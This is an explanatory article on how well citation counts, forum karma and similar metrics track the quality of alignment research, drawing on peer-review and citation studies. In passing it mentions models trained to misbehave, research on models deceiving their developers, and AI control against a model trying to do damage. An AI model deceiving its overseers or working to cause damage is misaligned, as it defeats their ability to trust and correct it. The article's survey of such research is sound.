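# Citations, forum karma and other metrics as measures of alignment research quality

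## What are these metrics, and what could "quality" mean in alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. People who fund this work, hire for it or choose what to read often rely on numbers. The most common is the citation count, which is the number of indexed documents that list a work among their references. The h-index summarizes a researcher's citation record in one number. Karma is the weighted sum of votes on a post at LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that host much of the field's informal work. On GitHub, a site that hosts public code, users can bookmark a project by starring it, and the project's page shows its total stars.

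These metrics are all proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of one that is harder to measure. Whether a proxy is good depends on what it stands in for, and what "quality" means in alignment research is less obvious than it sounds.

### Where the research appears

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found in a data-driven survey of the alignment literature. One covers systems that act in simulated or real environments, usually after training by trial and error, and another covers theoretical foundations. A third covers systems that do not act as agents, including large language models, and interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The remaining two are AI governance and "value alignment", the attempt to work out what people prefer and build systems that do not act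 against it. A mathematician proving theorems about idealised agents and an engineer fine-tuning a chatbot may both call their work alignment, though they read different papers and publish in different places.

The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting selected submissions in 2026, surveyed the existing places to publish alignment research when it set out its plans. Its founders had a motive to find fault with them because they were arguing for a new venue, but their account of how each one checks research is useful. They describe traditional journals as slow, with reviewers who often do not know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are faster, but their pool of reviewers is rushed and restricted. Workshops filter submissions only weakly. Preprints, company reports and forum posts come out immediately, but only the most popular reliably get a deep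 reading from experts.

| Channel | Who checks the work | Numbers it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Peer reviewers, slowly | Citations |
| Conference papers | Peer reviewers, to a deadline | Citations |
| Workshop papers | Reviewers, lightly | Citations, where a database indexes them |
| Preprints and company reports | Nobody, necessarily | Citations, where a database indexes them |
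| Forum posts | Readers who vote and comment | Karma, comment counts |
| Code, models and datasets | People who run them | GitHub stars, copies, downloads |

One project often appears in several of these channels and gets a different score in each, and nobody has a way to convert between the scores. A theorist who writes only forum posts may have high karma and almost no citations, and an engineer whose library much of the field uses may have neither karma nor citations.

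### Four meanings of quality

Evaluators of science in general usually divide research quality into rigour, originality and impact on science or society, as Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, explain. For alignment research it helps to split the last of these in two, which leaves four meanings:

- Soundness: the claims are true and the methods support them.
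- Originality: the work contains something that nobody had before.
- Usefulness to other researchers: people can build on it, or it changes what they do next.
- Effect on the safety of AI systems: some system, now or later, behaves better or fails less badly because the work exists.

A paper can easily be good in one of these senses and not in others. A replication that overturns a popular result may be sound and very useful without being original, and a new theorem may be correct but go unread. The Alignment Journal accepts papers on three criteria (correctness, insight and value) that roughly match the first three meanings, except that it requires insight rather than strict novelty. It considers a paper valuable if at least a few people in the field currently have no better use of their reading time. It also lists benchmark and dataset papers among the submissions it commonly declines without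 review, although a benchmark that many teams adopt is useful to them. None of the criteria covers whether any AI system became safer, which is reasonable for a journal because its reviewers would have no way to check.

Thelwall and colleagues report that Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), who looked at science at large, concluded that citations best reflect impact on science, the third of the four meanings. Citation counts may therefore undervalue work whose strength is its rigour, novelty or effect on society. This is plausible because a citation records that a later author had some reason to mention the work. Often the reason is that the work helped, but authors also cite to fill in background or to disagree, and few will have rerun the experiments before citing the work.

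In *Citation metrics covary with researchers’ assessments of the quality of their works*, Aksnes, Piro and Fossum (2023) asked researchers to rate their own publications for solidity, originality, scientific importance and societal impact, then compared the ratings with citations. All four were related to citations. Scientific importance had the closest relationship, though even that was not very strong. Researchers are not neutral judges of their own papers, and the study was not about alignment. But nothing about how these qualities relate to citations is specific to other fields, so scientific importance is probably the most closely related to citations in alignment research too.

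*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) set out to describe the dominant way of thinking about value in the field. It chose four "seed" papers by expert judgement and by Google Scholar citation counts above 1,000. Three of the four have human feedback or human preferences in their titles. A citation threshold is a fair way to find papers that influenced the field, but it would be a poor way to find the four soundest papers or the four that did most for safety.

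The last of these four qualities, effect on safety, is the field's purpose and the hardest to observe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the fact that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes that read a network's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then judge how far the results apply to the system they are worried about. The results in an alignment paper are therefore often proxies already, and a citation count adds another.

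Researchers can already score some safety effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a known failure in a target model. A separate evaluator scored each attempted fix using held-out data that the agents couldn't access. This was possible because someone had already described the failure and built a test for it. No such test exists for a failure that may first appear in a system nobody has trained yet.

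A method makes systems safer only if developers adopt it, and outsiders often cannot see what a company does in training. The credit a result deserves also depends on what would have happened without it, including whether another team would have found the same thing three months later. Research can also reduce safety. For example, a technique that makes models easier to steer may also make them more marketable, and so speed up the deployment of poorly understood systems.

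### Putting citation counts on one scale

Raw counts from different fields and years are not comparable, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The standard remedy is field normalisation. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, gives the usual form:

$$\tilde{C}_i = \frac{C_i}{E(C_i)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of citations to paper $i$, and $E(C_i)$ is the average number of citations for all papers in the same field and year. The world average score is always 1, and a paper with 30 citations in a field and year that average 10 scores 3.

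Averages are misleading when a few papers receive most of the citations. Suppose a field published five papers in a year, with 0, 2, 5, 13 and 480 citations. The average is 100, so dividing by it gives the second most cited paper a score of 0.13, which makes it look like a failure. Thelwall and colleagues avoid this by replacing every count $c$ with $\ln(1+c)$ before they average and divide. The same paper then scores about 1.13, which more fairly places it slightly above average.

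Either version of a normalised score requires someone to define the field. Thelwall and colleagues used the 326 narrow fields in Scopus, a large citation database, none of which is alignment. A normalised score will therefore compare a paper on the foundations of agency with the average paper in a much larger category, where most authors work on something else. Forum posts and code repositories have no established baseline.

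### What a correlation looks like

Much of the evidence on metrics comes as a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the same items. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. A short calculation converts values such as 0.3 and 0.5 into betting odds, which makes the difference between them easier to grasp.

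van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach*, use the example of students who sit exams in mathematics and geography. A pair of students is concordant if the one who did better in mathematics also did better in geography, and discordant if the order flips. Kendall's tau, one kind of rank correlation, is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. With no ties the two shares add up to 1, so the concordant share is $(1+\tau)/2$. Now assume that the two measures are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and together they form an oval cloud on a scatter plot. Then a result known as Greiner's relation connects tau to the ordinary correlation $r$ through $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$. Substitution gives the probability that the higher-scoring of two random papers is also the better one:

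$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

| Correlation r | Chance that the higher-scoring paper is the better one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the more cited of two papers is the better one six times in ten, compared with five in ten for a random pick. At that correlation and under the same assumption, even a paper that leads by two standard deviations on the metric is better only about 67% of the time.

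The assumption of joint normality is doubtful because citation counts are far from normally distributed. Traag reviews decades of attempts to describe them and concludes that they are approximately lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The formula still works if $r$ is the correlation on the rescaled values, because taking logarithms never changes which of two papers is ahead. It fails when a measure has few levels, because many pairs tie. The UK's national research assessment, for instance, puts nearly all work into four grades.

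Published studies often report Spearman's coefficient, the correlation between the two sets of ranks, instead of $r$. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives the formula for jointly normal variables as $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$, which is 0.48 when $r = 0.5$. A reader can use a Spearman figure as $r$ in the table with an error of less than one percentage point.

### Why correlations shrink among the best work

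A correlation also depends on which items the researcher sampled. It weakens when the sample includes only items that already scored high, an effect called range restriction. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, illustrates the general problem of a narrow sample with age and athletic performance. Someone who studied only college students would conclude that age hardly matters, yet toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy twenty-year-olds. If two jointly normal measures correlate at 0.5 across all papers, they correlate at only about 0.23 among the top tenth of papers ranked by one of them.

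Selecting on several traits at once can reverse a correlation. Small simulated a graduate admissions committee that saw two traits, each of which explained a quarter of the variation in later performance, and admitted the top 23% of applicants. Applicants who were weak on one trait got in only if they were strong on the other, so the admitted students' strengths and weaknesses partly cancelled out. Depending on how the committee weighted the traits, the correlation between a useful trait and performance among admitted students was far too low or even negative.

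*Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (2009), a study of grants in the social and behavioural sciences, shows the effect in real funding data. Referee scores correlated fairly strongly with who received money across all applications, but the correlation disappeared among only the successful applications and the 275 best-scoring rejected ones.

Funders have a worse version of the problem, because they normally see results only from the projects they paid for. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided this by tracking later citations, where these could be found, for 10,625 rejected submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. Even among these rejected papers, choosing by average review score led to more citations than choosing by lottery would have.

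People who compare alignment research usually compare work that has already been selected, such as that of shortlisted grant applicants or a year's most upvoted posts. A weak correlation between a metric and quality within such a group does not show that the metric is worthless across everything that was written. Conversely, a metric that separates strong from weak work across a whole field may be almost useless for ranking a committee's last ten candidates, and overlooking this is at least as serious a mistake.

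### Judging a paper and judging a person

Aksnes and colleagues conclude that citation metrics have low reliability for single articles but are more valid for groups of articles. The usual explanation is that luck, such as a boost from a famous co-author or publication in a bad week, averages out over enough papers.

Some of the improvement is an illusion, though. According to Traag, reported correlations between peer review and citations range from about 0.3 for individual papers to 0.97 for whole universities. The highest figures come from studies that compare totals, and both totals grow with the number of publications. Even if the two measures were unrelated per paper, their totals would correlate because large universities publish more papers.

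Averaging across papers helps much less for a single researcher than for a university, because the researcher has fewer papers. It also removes only the luck that differs from paper to paper. If someone works on a topic that few people cite, all of their papers are at the same disadvantage, and averaging more of them doesn't correct for it.

Judging a person also requires information that no paper's score provides, such as which part of a joint project was theirs and what they are likely to do next. Some valuable people barely show up in these metrics. Traag mentions the researcher who publishes little but maintains infrastructure that other people's output depends on. In an alignment team, that might be the engineer who keeps the evaluation code running but is named on few of the papers that rely on it.

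## How closely do citations follow expert judgements of a paper?

Studies usually test whether citations track quality by comparing citation counts with scores from experts who have read the same papers. The largest such comparison uses the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment that directs about £2 billion of research funding a year to UK universities. For its 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts graded 185,594 pieces of work for originality, significance and rigour, on a scale from "recognised nationally" to "world-leading".

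### The UK's research assessment

Thelwall and colleagues had access to the provisional grades before the organisers deleted them for legal reasons. They compared the grades with field-normalised citations for 87,739 journal articles from 2014 to 2018. Correlations across the assessment's 34 subject areas ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, with the highest in chemistry. They were also high in physics, biology and medicine, lowest in the arts and humanities, and mostly in between in engineering and the social sciences. In the mathematical sciences the correlation was 0.35. Ignoring ties between grades, that means the more cited of two articles has the higher grade about 61% of the time.

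Computer science is the subject area closest to most alignment research, but the study is less useful there than its size suggests, because it covers only journal articles and machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. It also cannot cover preprints and forum posts that nobody submitted to the REF.

The experts' grades are imperfect too. Two experts scored each piece of work, and each expert scored about 370 pieces in roughly a year. Some panels lacked specialists in the topics they had to grade. In 11 of the 34 areas, experts who disagreed could consult citation data, so citations may have influenced the grades and inflated their agreement in those areas. Researchers submitted what they considered their best work, and 84% of the articles received one of the top two grades. This narrow range tends to lower the correlation, so it could be higher across everything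 that UK researchers wrote.

A journal's prestige could also make citations and expert grades agree even if neither tracks quality. The correlation was unusually high among articles in multidisciplinary journals, and Thelwall and colleagues presume this is because articles in journals such as *Nature* and *Science* get both high grades and many citations. Those articles may be better, or the journal's name may impress both graders and citing authors.

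Thelwall and colleagues looked for a citation count above which every article was excellent by examining the 25 or so most cited articles in each subject area. There was no area where all of these articles got the top grade, although seven areas came close. In most areas, an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to miss the top grade. Some articles are famous for being wrong, such as the fraudulent one that linked the MMR vaccine to autism, but they are too rare to explain the result. Articles that experts consider good but not outstanding often become some of the most cited in their field. A reading list of the most cited alignment papers probably includes such papers too.

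Large differences in citations also mean less than they seem to. The average grade rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the citation count, at least if the four grades are treated as evenly spaced. The difference in expected grade between articles with 1,000 and 100 citations is therefore about the same as between articles with 100 and 10.

Audience size is one reason why citation counts and expert grades differ. *Why are co-authored academic articles more cited* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) used the same assessment to check whether articles with more authors were better or only better known. In the health, life and physical sciences, articles with more authors tended to get higher grades, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. In engineering and the social sciences, the link was weak or absent. Yet in some fields where larger teams did not produce better work, their articles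 still attracted more citations, plausibly because each author has colleagues who hear about the paper and later cite it. Alignment papers from large company teams could benefit in the same way, though nobody has run this comparison on them.

### How much do experts agree with each other?

A weak correlation between citations and expert scores may arise because experts disagree with each other. Machine-learning conferences have measured this disagreement by having two groups of reviewers judge the same papers. This evidence is more relevant to alignment research than evidence from the REF because many alignment papers go through these conferences.

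NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each to two independent committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

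| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but a rerun of either conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is uncertain because it depends on fewer than 50 acceptances per committee. The 2021 experiment was more than five times larger and had almost the same result. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 without duplicate committees. Its simulation with three reviewers per paper matched the 23.0% disagreement measured at NeurIPS in 2021.

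The committees agreed more consistently on rejections than on acceptances. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. They rarely agreed on which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight", which NeurIPS gives its favourite papers in addition to a poster. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. A hiring manager who treats a spotlight as proof that a paper stands out from other accepted papers is relying on a choice that another committee would probably not have made.

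Cortes and Lawrence used a simple model to work out where the disagreement came from. It splits the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score that all of the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's private opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once scores were corrected for generosity, private opinion accounted for about half of their variation.

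They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But the committees' scores were averages over at least three reviewers, and averaging should cancel much of the private opinion if reviewers form it independently. The model then predicts a correlation of about $1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75$, well above 0.55. This may be because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and move towards each other's views. Their agreement would then inflate the model's estimate of how much scores depend on the paper itself, since another committee might have settled on a different view.

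This noise limits how closely any metric can match review scores. Even a metric that perfectly measured what the two committees' scores have in common would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$ with one committee's scores, the square root of the correlation between the committees. A correlation of 0.4 between citations and review scores is therefore a little over half of what is possible, and comparing it with 1 underrates citations as a metric.

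Even people who know the papers well disagree about their quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors who had submitted several papers together, and found that co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better about a third of the time. A correlation of 0.5 would produce this rate of disagreement, on the assumptions behind the conversion table in the previous section. Some of the disagreement may be about what makes a paper good, since one author may value the theorem and another the experiment.

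### Do review scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers. The correlation with review scores was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other good venues, and found a correlation of 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

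Part of the problem was that the reviewers' main score mixed rigour, clarity, originality and significance. Among accepted papers, reviewers' separate judgements of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with later citations at 0.16. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that a clearly written paper makes reviewers confident and is also easier for later authors to use. If so, citations partly reflect clear writing, which helps readers but is weak evidence that a result is true.

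Two studies of ICLR report higher correlations when they pool accepted and rejected papers: *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020), which covers the 2020 conference, and *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), which covers the 2025 conference.

| Conference | All papers | Accepted | Rejected |
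|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | Not reported | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 | 0.46 | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 (including withdrawn) |
| ICLR 2025 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Tran and colleagues attribute most of their 0.46 correlation to exposure. Papers with high scores get into the conference, more people see them there, and some of those people cite them. On this view, acceptance itself causes many of the citations, so the correlation within each group is a fairer estimate of how well reviewers can predict citations.

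Exposure probably matters, but range restriction alone would lower the correlations within the accepted and rejected groups. If a conference accepted exactly its top-scoring quarter, and scores and citations were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.46, the correlation would fall to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. Tran and colleagues found 0.17 and 0.22. Range restriction could therefore account for more than half of the drop, which leaves a smaller role for exposure than they suggest.

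Scores still predict citations among papers that a conference rejected, so acceptance there cannot be the only reason that scores and citations are linked. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found the same tendency at ICLR from 2017 to 2019, and Wang's study of rejected ICLR papers also supports this. The 2021 study also found that reviewers tended to disagree about heavily cited papers. Average scores hide that disagreement, so a committee that ranks papers by them may pass over some of those that later matter most to other researchers.

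Much of the difference between Huang and Zhou's correlation of 0.57 and the lower earlier results probably comes from how they chose the papers. They wanted to compare human reviewers with language models, so they picked 232 submissions spread evenly across most of the scoring scale, with every available paper at the extremes. A real pool of submissions has far more papers in the middle, where reviewers find it hardest to tell them apart. The standard deviation of scores was 2.16 in their sample and 1.16 among all scored submissions that year. If scores in the citation analysis were as spread out as in the full sample of 232, the usual correction for range gives a correlation of about 0.35 in an ordinary pool.

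The citation analysis also covers only 126 of the 232 papers, because a paper had to appear in Semantic Scholar, a citation database, with a standard identifier and at least one citation. This favours papers that their authors had circulated well. Only 34 of the 126 were rejected papers, so the true correlation in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. The correlation for accepted papers is less uncertain and clearly higher than at NeurIPS in 2014. However, the sample included unusually many papers with very high scores, so scores varied more even among accepted papers, which leaves more room for a correlation with citations. Human scores also correlated with citations more strongly than did scores from any of the five language-model methods that Huang and Zhou tried, the best of which reached 0.38.

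The choice of database made an even larger difference. Huang and Zhou had first collected citation counts from another source in March 2026, and those counts had a correlation of only 0.19 with human scores, which would have suggested that reviewers barely predict citations. That source had indexed recent work badly. Of the 123 papers in both collections, it listed 57% as uncited, while the later collection listed 8% as uncited at the same cutoff date. A low count for an alignment paper only a year or two old may likewise mean that the database has not yet indexed the work that cites it.

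These conference studies test whether reviewers can predict citations, while the REF study judges citations against expert grades. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which measure is wrong when they disagree. The near-zero correlation among accepted NeurIPS papers could mean that reviewers cannot recognise the best work, or that citations among good papers depend mostly on topic, publicity and early luck. Cortes and Lawrence call citations a flawed proxy for impact, chosen because they are objective and available for hundreds of papers.

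Agreement between citations and expert judgements is also ambiguous, because the two may share a bias. Tran and colleagues found that among papers with the same average review score, the officials who decide acceptance favoured those whose last author had a strong citation record. The advantage for an average last author was about 0.16 review-score points. Since famous authors also attract citations for other reasons, reputation may explain some of the agreement between acceptance and citations.

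### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Comparing papers by the same author removes much of the effect of fame. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) did this in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*. Just after the submission deadline for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers by quality, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. Because they had to rank their papers, authors could not praise them all equally.

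The researchers then counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers that they could match reliably. Papers that authors had ranked first averaged about 20 citations, twice as many as the papers they had ranked last. The ratio was also about two among accepted and rejected papers separately, and it held when the researchers removed self-citations. The first-ranked and last-ranked papers had gone online at almost the same time on average.

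A few highly cited papers produced much of this gap. Among accepted papers, those their authors ranked highest averaged 27 citations and those ranked lowest averaged 14, but the medians were only 8 and 6. Authors' rankings were more useful for identifying the few papers that became highly cited. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the top choice of at least one author. Many authors had only two or three papers to rank, so some of these matches could be due to chance. The 797 authors in the citation analysis could have ranked at most 797 of the 1,527 papers first, so chance alone could have accounted for up to 11 or 12 of the 22, clearly fewer than the 17 observed.

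Su and colleagues argue that authors predict their papers' citations better than reviewers do, but their significance tests do not establish this. Among accepted papers, the ones that reviewers scored highest for each author averaged 26 citations, compared with 18 for the ones they scored lowest, a gap that was not statistically significant. The gap was significant when papers were sorted by their authors' own rankings. A significant result for one method and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the methods differ, particularly when a single paper with 979 citations can shift an average. That paper was its authors' first choice but received a lower review score than their other submissions. Among the 22 most cited papers, 14 had an author's highest initial review score, close to the 17 that authors had ranked first.

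Authors may also have known things that have little to do with quality. More than a quarter of the submissions were online before the deadline, so some authors could already have seen how readers were responding. They would also know which topics were becoming fashionable. The study therefore supports asking authors which of their papers will be influential, and ICML announced that it would use such rankings in its 2026 decisions. This is not evidence that the most cited papers were the best, because citations were the study's only main measure of success. Funders of alignment research could easily ask applicants to rank their own past papers, though applicants may rank strategically once money depends on the answer.

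### Why whole departments are easier to judge

Citations seem to be a much better guide for comparing departments. Thelwall and colleagues review studies that compared departments' average citations with their average peer review scores. In the UK, the correlations were 0.9 for psychology, 0.8 for library and information science, 0.7 for genetics and 0.5 for anatomy. An Italian study of institutions found correlations of 0.8 for physics and 0.6 for chemistry. These studies used averages, so they avoid the problem with totals that Traag described.

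Averaging does not raise a correlation automatically. If someone dealt papers to departments at random, the departments' averages would correlate exactly as well as single papers do, because averaging would shrink the differences in quality as much as the noise. The correlation rises only if some departments really are better than others and their citations reflect it. Suppose that a share $b$ of the variation in both measures lies between departments. Let $\rho_B$ be the correlation between departments' long-run averages and $\rho_W$ the correlation among papers within a department. Averages over $n$ papers per department then correlate at

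$$r_n = \frac{b\,\rho_B + (1-b)\,\rho_W/n}{b + (1-b)/n}$$

As an invented example, take $b = 0.1$, $\rho_B = 0.9$ and $\rho_W = 0.3$.

| Papers per department | Correlation between averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.81 |

With these numbers, the same metric is a weak guide to a single paper but a good guide to a large department, so the sceptical and favourable studies can both be right. A funder comparing alignment groups after a two-year grant may have only five or ten papers from each, which puts the comparison in the upper half of the table.

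Alignment groups may also have a lower $\rho_B$ than psychology departments. A psychology department covers many topics, so differences in citation habits between topics partly cancel out, but an alignment group often works on only one or two. If one group studies the theoretical foundations of agency and another fine-tunes language models, the gap in their average citations will largely reflect how many people work on each subject. The closest evidence on units of this size is a Norwegian study of research groups within a single university, described in Thelwall and colleagues' review. Citation indicators in that study correlated only weakly with expert panels' ratings of the groups.

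## What do citation counts leave out or distort in alignment research?

AI safety articles are cited about twice as often as the average AI article. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that publishes data on research, covers articles from 2017 to 2022 and gives averages of 33 citations for AI safety and 16 for AI as a whole. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covers 2018 to 2023 and gives averages of 28 and 16.

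These averages are weak evidence about alignment research because ETO deliberately defines safety very broadly. It trained a machine-learning model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and it warns that the model sometimes selects the wrong ones. The model found about 45,000 articles for the later period. ETO's prominent clusters of safety research include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Research on whether a model might deceive its developers is probably a small part of the total.

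A small share of articles also receives most of the citations. In ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024, the 11,829 US articles average 48.1 citations each. The 1,643 of them that are among the most cited AI safety articles worldwide average 235.3. These figures imply that 14% of the US articles received about 68% of the citations, and that the rest averaged about 18.

ETO's editions are also hard to reconcile. In the update, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, have authors at American organisations. The newer tables list only 11,829 such articles for a window one year later, even though they also show US output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO probably changed its data or classifier between editions, so the drop from 33 to 28 may not reflect any change in how people cite safety research.

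A narrower count from 2026 used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026. The model classed 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety, and the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The count's creators warn that it leaves out rejected papers and work that was never submitted, such as preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It includes only nine papers on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, and five on model organisms. There is almost certainly more research on both topics than that.

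### Work that the databases miss

A database counts a citation only if it has indexed both the citing work and the cited one. If it hasn't indexed a forum post, it misses both the journal articles that cite the post and the post's own citations of papers. A paper whose readers mostly write on forums will therefore look less useful than it was.

Google Scholar, the largest of these databases, crawls pages automatically to build its index, which works better when a page's code has tags for the title, author and date. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, complained that neither forum offered an easy way to cite its posts, although the mathematics site MathOverflow did. The owner of gwern.net replied that a small set of tags had got his own pages into Google Scholar. In another thread, *What are the requirements for being citable*, a commenter doubted that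 enough of LessWrong was in a suitable format but thought the Alignment Forum might qualify.

Google Scholar's coverage of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a related site, has been patchy. According to *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a search found only about 48 entries from the whole forum, and some had the wrong title. One commenter thought that Google was finding these posts because academic articles had cited them. If so, an academic article has to cite a post before academics can find it on Google Scholar.

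*Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* suggests that policy reports ignore research on these forums partly for lack of a citation tool. This is a guess about how analysts work, but a former research consultant has described a similar habit. When summarising evidence for governments and companies, the consultant almost always left out anything that wasn't in Google Scholar or the publication repositories.

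Authors can avoid the problem by turning a post into a preprint, but this takes work. One author logged 89 hours on a conversion, and a colleague estimated his own contribution at another 20 to 60. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv can also refuse a submission. They twice rejected Neel Nanda's study of how a small network suddenly learns to generalise, the second time after he had typeset it like a conventional paper.

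Leaving out forum posts can change whether the field appears to be growing or shrinking. *AI safety* (2020) noted that the field had survey papers but no quantitative analysis of its own research. An early attempt to fill this gap was a bibliography of research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. It covered about 360 conventional papers and reports produced by safety organisations from 2016 to 2020, with citation counts for nearly all of them. The organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but a wider count that included blog posts rose from 125 to 161. The compilers could not explain the fall and warned that their coverage of blog posts was haphazard and their 2020 data incomplete. The bibliography also missed unreleased research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment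 organisations, had by then stopped publishing its work by default.

Citation databases can also miss company reports. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six US universities and took most of their data from OpenAlex, a free citation database. OpenAlex omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites, and it had no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' sites.

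The dataset still missed about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions, because it held only an earlier version with no citation information. OpenAI's recorded total was 17,709 citations over 64 papers, after splitting credit for joint papers with co-authors at other organisations. The missing citations would have raised its average from about 280 to about 480 per paper. An evaluator who compares organisations should check that the database contains each one's best-known work before trusting any average.

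### Large topics, small topics and the choice of comparison field

People often assume that papers on large topics get more citations because more authors are available to cite them. This is true of the most successful papers but not necessarily of the average one. Suppose that a topic publishes $P$ papers in one year and $P'$ papers in later years, and that each later paper cites $r$ of the original ones. The original papers then average

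$$\bar{C} = r\,\frac{P'}{P}$$

citations. Doubling the size of the whole topic doubles both $P$ and $P'$, which leaves the average unchanged because the extra citations have twice as many papers to go to. The average rises if the topic is growing, if its authors write longer reference lists or if people in other fields cite it too. The three conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024, so the 2023 papers had an unusually large audience for their number.

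A paper can collect more citations when there are more papers on its topic. The conference count contains 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. If every other paper on its topic cited it, an interpretability paper would have 656 citations from this set and an agent foundations paper would have 26. Ranking papers by raw citations will therefore fill the top places with interpretability papers even if the best work on both topics is equally good.

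Field normalisation is meant to correct for differences in citation rates between fields, but the result depends heavily on the comparison field. For example, a hypothetical theory paper with 40 citations in a niche that averages 10 would score 4, while a fine-tuning paper with 120 citations in a topic that averages 100 would score 1.2. If both were compared with the same broader field, the fine-tuning paper would score three times as high as the theory paper.

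| Comparison field | Theory paper | Fine-tuning paper |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw citations) | 40 | 120 |
| Each paper's own topic (averages of 10 and 100) | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| AI safety, as ETO defines it (average of 28) | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| All AI research (average of 16) | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The theory paper ranks higher when each paper is compared with others on its own topic, and lower in every other row. ETO's averages are only rough baselines because they mix publication years, but better ones would not change the order, since dividing both papers' citation counts by the same number never changes which is higher.

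Normalising citation counts by topic and comparing papers across topics can both mislead. Normalising by topic treats the average paper in every topic as equally valuable, which favours a topic that is small because most researchers examined it and found little there. Using raw citations or one broad baseline penalises important topics that few people have taken up. A funder who wants to support neglected work has good reason to compare papers within a topic, but has to judge separately whether the topic deserves more attention.

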